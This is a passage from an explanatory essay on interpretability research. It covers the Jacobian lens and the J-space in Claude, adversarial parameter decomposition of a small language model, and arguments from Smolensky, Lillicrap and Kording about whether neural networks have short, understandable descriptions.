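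The result for numbers is puzzling because the lens can display intermediate values in arithmetic. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of Opus 4.5's readouts in that order. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that does not match its vectors for number words. The second explanation is plausible because some other language models represent a number by its position on several circles, which need not match the direction for the number's name.

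The most informative test represented each concept as a vector computed without the lens. The researchers averaged Claude's activations over prompts that all implied the same intermediate, such as China, and subtracted the average for all intermediates. They then split this vector into its J-space component and the rest, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

| Part swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Trials with the matching answer |
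|---|---|---|
| J-space component | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Everything else | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space strengths held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The larger part therefore has most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers. The method somewhat favors the J-space component because it selects directions by their effect on output words. But that does not explain why a direction chosen for its effect on the word "France" would lead Claude to answer "Paris".

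The result of a step in a distributed computation can therefore be much simpler than the step itself. Thousands of neurons may contribute to identifying a spider, yet one direction with a recognisable label can carry the result to the next step. Nanda points out that the lens finds such variables but reveals little about the algorithms that compute them. For example, it would show that a model had recalled "basketball" without explaining the lookup, which Google DeepMind's team could not explain either.

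### A few dozen words at a time

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, the researchers added vectors to a reconstruction of the activations until the next one improved it no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median was about 25. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, points out that this does not mean the vectors use 10% of the dimensions or carry 10% of the information.

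The 25 vectors also do not represent 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were among the top 25 readouts at any one comma, even counting every layer where the J-space operates, and only one or two were there at a single layer. When the list contained 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared after Claude had read only the first few, so the vectors apparently represented the shared category. When a list changed from animals to colours, colour words replaced the animals almost immediately.

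Computation seems to take up more capacity than holding a concept. The researchers told Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. With two unrelated concepts, wherever one appeared in the readout, the other appeared too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they did not interfere. With a concept and an arithmetic problem, the concept and the answer appeared together only 9% of the time, against an expected 29%. The answer appeared in the readout at some point in the sentence in 72% of these trials, down from 95% when Claude had only the arithmetic to do.

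If layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the J-space operates from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers the readouts are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the next token. The researchers set these boundaries using statistics from the lens itself, so the early layers might contain wordlike content that the lens does not detect.

One test of the lower boundary did not depend on the lens. The researchers blended the initial vectors for two country names and inserted the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This suggests that something changes at that depth, but it does not show that earlier layers contain nothing Claude could put into words.

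### What Claude does without the J-space

The same information can be present both inside and outside the J-space, and different tasks use different versions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" was in the readout during all four tasks, including the two that did not depend on it.

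The separation is sharper in line breaking. The researchers gave Claude a passage with a fixed line width and one of three tasks. In each task, they replaced any J-space number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Positions with numbers in the readout | Original response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Breaks the line at about the right width | Unchanged |
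| Give the line width | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | More than 20 | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its character count as a curve, and Sonnet 4.5 may need only a similar curve to break lines. It converts the count into a number word when a question requires one, even if the answer is only the letter F.

Instructions can also change only the wordlike version. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the readout, but a probe for the programming language, with its J-space component removed, hardly moved. In this and three similar experiments, real examples of the imagined property moved the probes by three to six standard deviations.

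Sparse autoencoder features give some idea of what else the J-lens does not capture. After the researchers excluded features that mainly produce the next token, at most about 15% aligned closely with a few J-lens vectors. Most of the others tracked details of syntax and layout, such as the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headers in academic papers.

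To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words Claude was about to say, so that the ablation would not simply block its answers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero in the heaviest version of the ablation. Claude also got worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions, and the ablated Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. The ablation hardly changed scores for sentiment classification, judging grammar, multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. It affected maths problems much less when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

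Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. The results also fit a division between tasks where the prompt supplied the answer or a few options, which included all the tasks where performance held up, and tasks where Claude had to produce its own content, where performance fell. Trivia questions often need only one step of recall, so Claude's worse performance on them fits this second description better. The Spanish and line-width experiments are stronger evidence for the researchers' account, because they hold the information constant and vary only how Claude has to use it.

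### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has one vector per token, so it detects words and phrases that span several tokens poorly. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, based on Claude's average activations just before each word. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. For example, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the composer's nationality in Claude's answer from Russian to German. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes gave the final answer too early.

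A list also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct statement about spiders or to three unrelated thoughts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) describes a causal test of whether the J-space ties concepts to their roles, with controls for weak measurement and for quirks of a tool or model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that such structure may exist and that their method would not detect it. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they could not interpret some of the readouts.

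The lens averages Jacobians that reflect two kinds of effect. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest Jacobians mostly either link a position to its immediate output or involve a few positions that affect or depend on many others. The first kind predicts the next words, and the second corresponds more closely to concepts. The paper proposes discarding the weaker Jacobians as noise and separating the two kinds.

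### Criticism and replications

Nanda reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B and finds the evidence for a store of intermediate variables compelling, though he is less convinced by some of the more specific claims about its properties. He regards the J-space as a noisy approximation of this store, not the store itself, and expects the lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives. The noise should affect interventions more than readouts, because removing an inaccurate direction leaves part of the concept behind and disturbs other things.

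Tests on other open models are consistent with this. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that when the direction for a prompt's key concept was removed, 72% of correct answers stayed correct in a Qwen model, as did 71% and 61% in two models that run the same layers repeatedly. All of them stayed correct when the direction for an unrelated word was removed instead. The key concept's direction therefore matters, but most answers stay correct without it.

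In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the J-space method itself is flawed, including its focus on representations that a model can put into words, and that no additional experiment or control can fix it. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article, lists three of his more specific objections: the older logit lens already captures much of the structure, the researchers chose the layer boundaries after seeing the results, and open models show no clear division into three groups of layers.

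Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues concede much of the first point. They call the logit lens very useful in practice, but on two-step prompts, removing J-lens directions changed Claude's output about twice as much as removing logit-lens directions. The J-lens's advantage can be smaller in other tests. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that in the open model Minerva-7B, the J-lens revealed a suppressed answer on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. In one example, though, the J-lens showed relevant painters for a question about the Mona Lisa at 16% of the model's depth, where the logit lens showed nothing related.

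They also describe their upper layer boundary as somewhat post hoc. For the lower boundary, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared nine open models that process both images and text. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the arrangement of J-lens vectors changed at about the depth where the J-space seemed to begin. The layers were much less distinct in the Gemma 3 models, and the 12-billion-parameter version showed hardly any change. So not every model has a sharp boundary, but the lens may work without one. *J-Space* applied it to Gemma 3 4B, one of the less clearly divided models, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" topped the readout at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

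Hoel's concern about words is harder to answer, because searching the vocabulary cannot find a shared store that is not wordlike. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a possible example. In its experiment, swapping part of a model's state at one position reduced the rate at which the model accepted something from 46.7% to zero. Swapping only the J-space component, with either 5 or 200 J-lens vectors, left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, while swapping only the rest reduced it to zero. A random change of the same size outside the J-space reduced the rate only to 35.0%, so the effect depended on a specific direction that the lens did not capture.

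Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. They suggest, as a working definition, that a task could be called "automatic" if it does not depend on the J-space. The acceptance decision would then count as automatic, even though weighing evidence does not sound automatic. The definition would also make it impossible for any experiment to find flexible reasoning outside the J-space.

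## Attention computations spread across heads

The Jacobian lens shows some of what a model has computed, but not which weights computed it. To find those weights in attention layers, researchers have mostly studied one head at a time, because the architecture already divides each layer into heads, but the computation may not be divided the same way. In line breaking, for example, several heads each supplied part of a character count. Chughtai and colleagues noted that language models often contain many heads that seem to do the same thing on some inputs, and sketched how a model could fit three tasks into two heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes attention units learned from data, about 25% of which were spread across several heads.

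Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a more general approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of an entire small language model into pieces that can each span any number of heads, then examined what the pieces do.

### Splitting weights into pieces

This approach, parameter decomposition, has gone through three versions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They built the fifty-neuron model to test it. APD rewrites a network's weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that each input uses as few of them as possible. Apollo Research, where they developed APD, gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights used to look up this fact could form one component, even if they belong to many neurons.

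Each APD component needed as much memory as the entire network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the second version, SPD, which used much smaller pieces and tested them by removing random combinations, mainly in toy models. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the worst combination to remove.

Each piece in VPD is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ. It takes the dot product of the input with a read direction v and outputs that multiple of a write direction u. With v = (1, 1) and u = (0, 2), for example, the input (3, 1) gives 4 × (0, 2) = (0, 8). A weight matrix W is the sum of its pieces and a small remainder:

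W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

There can be more pieces than W has rows or columns, so the pieces can act on features in superposition. But countless different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. VPD chooses among them with three further demands:

1. Few pieces should matter on any input. A second network estimates the importance of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1, and training penalises high values.
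2. Each piece should be simple. An extra penalty on pieces that matter often encourages a piece with two unrelated jobs to split in two.
3. The model's predictions should stay the same when the unimportant pieces are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. A piece with importance g may keep any share of its strength from g to 1.

### Two pieces that cancel

The third demand is much stricter than a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose that on some input, piece A adds 5 points to the right answer's score, piece B subtracts 5, and the rest of the model adds 2.

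| What remains of A and B | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 2 |
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 7 |
| B only | −3 |
| All of A and half of B | 4.5 |

The weaker test compares only the first two rows, so it would count both pieces as unimportant. VPD's test covers every row and counts both as important. Because training penalises importance, it favours a different split of the weights that avoids such pairs, if one exists.

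Without this requirement, a decomposition could pass the weaker test and still have nothing to do with how the network works. For example, it could be a lookup table of the training data, with a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text and counts as unimportant on all others.

Random removals would expose A and B quickly, but they can miss the combined effect of many small pieces. Suppose 500 idle pieces each raise a score by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Removing a random half of the 1,000 typically changes the score by about 0.16, but removing only the 500 that lower the score raises it by 5. VPD therefore uses an optimiser to look for the most damaging removals. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without this search, they found removals that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

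The same arithmetic can make the test too strict. In a network that computes in superposition, idle circuits add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An optimiser that chooses removals separately for each text could make all the noise add up in one direction, so that a sound decomposition fails. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same removals for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. They do not know how robust a decomposition should be.

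### The decomposed model

The model has four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues allotted 38,912 pieces to its 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 were still in use after training. On average, 205 pieces are important at each token.

The original model's next-token prediction loss is 2.71. With only the decomposition's important pieces, the loss rises to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. So the decomposition loses a noticeable part of what the model learned.

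Its resistance to damaging removals is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the KL divergence between the new and original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means they are identical. After 160 steps, it was 25. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal.

### One operation in several heads

An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, as the boundary heads did with line widths. The query weights for all the heads in a layer form one matrix, and the key weights form another. A piece of the query matrix therefore has one read direction and a write direction divided into sections, one for each head.

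Each head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of a query piece and a key piece. Each pair's contribution is the strength of the query piece at the current token, multiplied by the strength of the key piece at the earlier token and by the overlap between their write directions in that head. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the overlap is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 0.6 to the second's. The model rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the overlap depends on how far apart the tokens are.

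In layer 1, the second of the four, every query and key piece has weight in more than one head. This alone is weak evidence that the heads share computations, because some of the weight might have no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore looked at what particular pairs do.

The clearest case is attention to the previous token. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on that token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head, but several other heads attend to the previous token too. A single pair of pieces accounts for this behaviour across the heads. The two pieces are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and their overlap is largest at short distances. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

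Several heads seem to share this simple pattern because together they can copy more information than one head could. Each head can copy at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Five of the six heads take part at least weakly, and the dimensions they read overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. Together they could therefore copy up to 640 dimensions of the previous token's vector. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this weak evidence for the explanation.

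The same query piece works with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, which can be many tokens back for one head but must be very recent for another. This information could help the model close brackets or continue a list.

A third, more specialised behaviour detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". It combines a query piece that responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems" and "remains", with a key piece that responds to "it". The query piece responds to most of these verbs, but it usually matters only when a word such as "it" or "there" came before. After "she", for example, it activates with little effect because there is no matching key. The pair acts mainly in one head and slightly in a second, and it sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an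 earlier sentence. Another key piece, mainly for "there" and "here", partly duplicates this function.

These behaviours show that the extent of sharing varies a lot within one layer. They do not show superposition of attention heads, which Bushnaq and colleagues define as a layer spreading computations over fewer heads than there are computations.

### From "princess" to "her"

The researchers followed a computation through all four layers using the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction even while a new optimiser searches for damaging removals, and found a set of 150 pieces.

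The two strongest paths through these pieces are easy to describe:

- At "princess", pieces in the first MLP layer pick up that the word is female. Attention in the last layer copies this to "lost" as part of its general previous-token behaviour, and an output piece there raises the score of "her". Removing this output piece from the model changes its top prediction to "his".
- At "lost", MLP pieces recognise a verb and raise the scores of pronouns that may follow it.

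A search without the optimiser found only six pieces, which match these two paths almost exactly. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set.

| Pieces kept | All others removed | Others removed at random | Others removed to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces look like an excellent explanation under the usual test of faithfulness, which ablates everything outside a circuit. They even produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that they leave out pieces that support other answers. They also leave out the pieces that suppress those answers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, because few researchers have tested theirs against the most damaging ablations.

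How much the flaw matters depends on what the explanation is for. No ordinary text would cause the removals that the optimiser finds, and the six pieces identify the main route from "princess" to "her". But they would be a poor guide to what happens after someone changes other parts of the model. The 150-piece account is more complete, but the researchers did not try to understand all of it.

The matching sentence about a prince gave a set of 160 pieces, 95 of which were also among the 150. The six-piece version for the prince predicted "his" even for the princess, so "his" may be the model's default unless something indicates a woman.

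Closing a bracket takes more attention layers. In `< u , v >`, information about the opening bracket reaches `v` through three of them, and the second relies partly on what the first copied. Removing the pieces that the first of these layers outputs at `v` lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. With only the 158 selected pieces and no damaging removals, the same ablation leaves the probability at almost 1, so an ablation inside a simplified circuit can understate how much the model depends on a part.

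### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with the transcoders that attribution graphs usually rely on by replacing all four MLP layers with one or the other. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the model's loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting the parts. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final predictions, and the transcoders only to imitate each layer.

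They therefore trained other transcoders to preserve the final predictions too. Some received each layer's original input during training, and others received inputs that included errors from transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows the increase in loss under both conditions.

| Method | Original inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 |
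| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | about 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32–0.42 | about 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders do as well as VPD or better in the condition they were trained for, but much worse in the other. Some of them had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original layers never have to do. VPD uses parts of the original weights and the original neurons, so its computation has less room to differ from the original.

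VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, where one broad feature breaks into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. A larger dictionary might replace a feature for opening brackets with separate features for round, square and angled ones, even though the network treats them all alike. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. In one comparison, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, against 2.7% of the pieces in a small VPD decomposition.

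The requirement about removals explains the difference. Suppose VPD replaced a piece that outputs 1 with ten near-copies, each responsible for a different kind of bracket. Any one of them alone would give the right output. But for any one kind of bracket, the other nine would count as unimportant, so the optimiser could leave them on, and the output would rise to about 10.

The number of pieces VPD finds is stable, but the pieces themselves vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting values, the best matches between read or write directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for standard single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, it would be misleading to call any one set of pieces "the mechanisms" of the network.

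### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece has one function, changing its write direction should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found six pieces in one MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`, but hardly to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these pieces with a direction that raises the score of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as `:o`.

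The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With only ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The manual edit needed no examples of its own, but it did need the decomposition. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had pieces devoted to it, so the result does not show how often such edits would work.

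Another possibility is to train only selected pieces. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports that performance improved when training was narrowed to the one piece that mentioned only German.

### What the pieces leave unexplained

The pieces describe what the weights read and write, but not what the neurons do in between. In an MLP layer, pieces of the first matrix feed 3,072 neurons, and pieces of the second matrix read the results. Because the neurons are nonlinear, two pieces can have an effect together that neither has alone. Each arrow in the princess graph reduces these interactions to one number that holds only for that prompt, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph.

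Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how often two pieces strongly affect the same neurons at the same token. In the first MLP layer, most pairs rarely did. Many of the exceptions were pairs of closely related pieces, or involved a few pieces that interact with almost everything. This would make the nonlinear part easier to describe, but the estimate doesn't measure any effect on the output. The second MLP layer had many more interactions, which may mean its decomposition is faulty.

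The method also relies on different circuits being active at different times. In a discussion of the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers said the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token.

The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Training ran for 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the amount used to train that model, and every step included several rounds of searching for damaging removals. Several settings also need adjusting for each new model.

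### Larger models

The May 2026 announcement described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reported a less encouraging test that September in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

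In the first of two main tests, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activate one piece and one that activates a different piece. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The second test removed the pieces that most affect a chosen feature and measured how concentrated the effect was on that feature. A score of 1 means the effect was no more concentrated than when random pieces were removed.

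| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out | ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Concentration of edits | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Concentration of edits | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were about as hard to interpret as random groups of texts. This may be partly due to the settings, since VPD needs careful tuning. Cao and colleagues think the main problem is that VPD learns from the model's final output, which is many layers away from the matrix. ASPD instead learns to reproduce the matrix's own output. Like a sparse autoencoder, it also learns a sparse list of features for the residual stream, and each feature switches one piece on or off.

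ASPD achieves this by dropping VPD's strictest requirement. It only requires the active pieces to work when all the others are off, so the cancelling pair A and B would pass. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's removal requirements, which had mixed or harmful effects on their scores, but those scores do not measure resistance to damaging removals. Nobody has yet shown that pieces from a model of this size can be both easy to interpret and robust in VPD's sense.

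Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 pieces. They looked for a circuit that other researchers had described in terms of heads. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the circuit helps the model predict "Mary" by reducing attention to the repeated name. ASPD found pieces in two earlier heads that detect repetition and feed a later head. Removing one query piece and one key piece from that head largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. But some pieces were broader than the known mechanism. One responded to the token after any name, whereas the circuit depends on which name it was.

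## When a short, understandable description exists

All seven computations, from the fifty-neuron network to the attention layers of a language model, depend on many parts. Researchers could describe some in a line or two and others hardly at all. The table compares how many units take part in each computation, whether a person can understand a single unit alone, whether a short rule covers all the units, and how much of the computation the description recovers.

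| Computation | Units taking part | Is one unit understandable alone? | Short rule for all of them | What the account recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 functions in 50 neurons | 5–7 neurons per function | No, each serves 10–12 functions | Yes, codewords and three numbers | Loss 1.13 times the network's |
| Addition modulo 113 | Most of 512 neurons | Only as one phase of a wave | Yes, a sum of five cosines | 95% of the variance in the scores, and every answer |
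| Two-digit addition | About 3,200 neurons in Llama 3 8B | Often, as a rule of thumb | Partly, adding angles on several circles | About three quarters of the neurons' performance in GPT-J |
| Line breaking | 11 counting heads, about three boundary heads | Often, as a range of counts | For most steps, curves and rotations | Right ranking of line ends 91% of the time, but no full replacement |
| Recalling an athlete's sport | About 50,000 neurons | Rarely | None found | Where the lookup happens, but not how |
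| Silent reasoning steps | About 25 word directions at a time | Usually | Only for passing results on | Matching answers after 54–70% of swaps |
| Attention across heads | About 205 weight pieces per token in the whole model | Sometimes | Only for single behaviours | Loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 |

The number of units is a poor guide to how long the description has to be. Hundreds of neurons add modulo 113, but one formula describes them because they differ mainly in frequency and phase. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives a more extreme example, a linear network of 5,000 neurons. Its connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe the state of all the neurons.

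The cases point to three obstacles, each needing a different remedy. First, an account can have too many parts. The 150 weight pieces that predict "her" after "The princess lost" are a fairly complete account, but nobody tried to understand them all, and that would be practical only with a rule that covers many pieces at once. Second, some parts, such as the neurons that look up sports, have no familiar meaning, so describing them would take new concepts. Third, several explanations can fit equally well, as the Clock and the Pizza did until researchers found tests that distinguish them.

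A description can also be short at one level and long at another. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what a system computes, by which steps, and with which physical parts. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, may do so by adding decimal digits and carrying, and may be made of gears or silicon. The modular-addition network has a fairly short description at all three levels. In the athlete example, researchers know the questions and answers and can read every weight, but they don't know the steps in between.

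### Exact laws below the level of concepts

Doubts about short descriptions long predate language models. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) discusses networks of simple units as models of intuitive skills, such as speaking one's native language. His argument starts from a trade-off between simple meanings and simple operations. A conventional program performs complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings, such as words, whereas a network's units only add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the total. If each unit also stood for one familiar concept, the network could do little more than spread activity between associated concepts, which Smolensky considered far too weak for answering questions or judging grammar.

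The meanings therefore have to be complicated instead. A familiar concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit belongs to many such patterns. The network's equations specify how units interact, so an analyst has to derive how patterns interact, usually only approximately. Smolensky concluded that complete, formal and precise descriptions are generally feasible only below the level of concepts. Descriptions in terms of concepts still exist, but each is incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared the lower level to quantum mechanics and the level of concepts to classical mechanics.

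A young child may say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed" for a while. This would be odd if the child had stored the rule "the past tense of go is went", but a neural network model of the English past tense can account for it. The weights that produce "went" are adequate when the network has learned only a few verbs, most of them irregular. As it learns more regular verbs, the same weights have to overcome a strong tendency to add "-ed". The rule only approximately summarizes weights that also serve other verbs.

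Smolensky offered all this as a hypothesis to organise research, and expected a substantial test to take at least a decade. Modular addition is now the best test available, and it supports him less than one might expect. The sum of five cosines is a formal description that covers every input. It is slightly imprecise, since it leaves out 5% of the variance and is more accurate at addition than the network itself. Smolensky allowed for such descriptions, which capture an idealised competence instead of actual performance, but modular addition shows how small the imprecision can be. He also thought that theory should establish where the approximation holds and why. Yip and colleagues later did this kind of work by deriving the high-level formula from the neurons and measuring its error.

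Interactions between patterns can also be simpler than Smolensky supposed. When researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" in Claude, the number of legs in its answer changed from 8 to 6. Someone who knew the meanings of the two words, but nothing about individual neurons, could have predicted this. But the wordlike directions account for only a small part of Claude's activations, and how Claude arrived at "spider" still has to be explained at the lower level. So Smolensky's argument is a good reason to expect some error in any conceptual description, but no reason to expect a large one.

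### Networks as records of the world

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that understanding a network requires a compact description, at least for people. A trained network's weights and elementary operations already describe it completely, yet nobody feels that this description explains how the network tells a cat from a dog.

Some skills have a short, understandable description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No comparably short set of rules is known for Go. Centuries of instruction books contain useful rules, but any small set of them leaves out much that a strong player needs. Lillicrap and Kording expect most human abilities to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil,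 children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. A network that performs as well as people must contain a vast number of such facts, and most of its information comes from them.

Lillicrap and Kording also reject an analogy between neural networks and gases. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each neuron, however, may be unique, and its connections may reflect everything the network has learned. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying the architecture, the training objective and the learning rule, which together fit into fewer than 100 lines of code.

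They concede that a compact description of trained networks may be found one day, and suggest that people would recognise it by being able to use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. The fifty-neuron network passes this test on a small scale, because researchers could build one that works nearly as well from generated codewords. The codewords are also nearly interchangeable.

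The fact-storing layers built at Stanford also pass the test, although their neurons don't have to mean anything and the method for building them requires the full list of facts as input. Being able to build a network is therefore not quite the same as understanding its parts.

For image recognition, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) replies that architecture and training are unlikely to be the shortest useful description. Only certain sets of weights work well, so they may share properties that people could state. The paper does not settle whether such a description would have to include the training images, which are as hard to compress as the facts about balloons.

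The cases suggest separating the information a network stores from the operations it performs on that information. The athletes' sports fit Lillicrap and Kording's argument almost perfectly, but some operations on stored information are short to describe. An induction head copies whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, and this rule does not get longer as the vocabulary grows. Boundary heads compare a character count with a line width in the same way for every text. Short descriptions seem to exist where a network treats many inputs alike, either because the task is uniform or because the inputs have an order or a mathematical structure, but not where each input needs its own entry.

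No one knows how much of a language model's computation has a short, understandable description. Researchers chose several of these cases because they hoped to find one, so the successes are not a representative sample.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way around Smolensky's trade-off. If single neurons have no conceptual meaning, perhaps directions in activation space do, and a long enough list of directions would restore the correspondence between parts and concepts. The strong form of this idea, which I will call the strong feature hypothesis, is that everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions and that a person can understand each direction alone. If both claims are true, a complete catalogue of features and their connections would fully explain the network. The weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions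 has good support, but it does not imply the strong one.

One objection is that a system can have knowledge without representing it anywhere. Suppose a chess program chooses move A over move B because a search through thousands of continuations gave A a better average result. Some variable must eventually record the choice, but no variable need record the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit and argued that some of it is unavoidable. If a program could move a knight correctly only by consulting an internal statement of the rule, something else would have to interpret that statement, so at some point there must be machinery that produces legal moves without consulting a stated rule.

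Another objection is that a part can have a clear job but no meaning outside the computation. Someone reading a program can easily understand a counter that tracks how many times a step has been repeated, but someone who sees only the texts on which the counter is high might never guess what it is for. The number of separate features is also partly a matter of choice. Three colours and three shapes give six features, but a larger dictionary could instead list all nine coloured shapes. It would reconstruct the activations well but hide that colour and shape vary independently.

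Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, show how relations between features can cause similar trouble. If a network represented a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, a duck on top of a capybara would look the same as a capybara on top of a duck. One solution is to transform each vector according to its role. With two fixed matrices A and B, the network can represent "x on top of y" as

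r = Ax + By.

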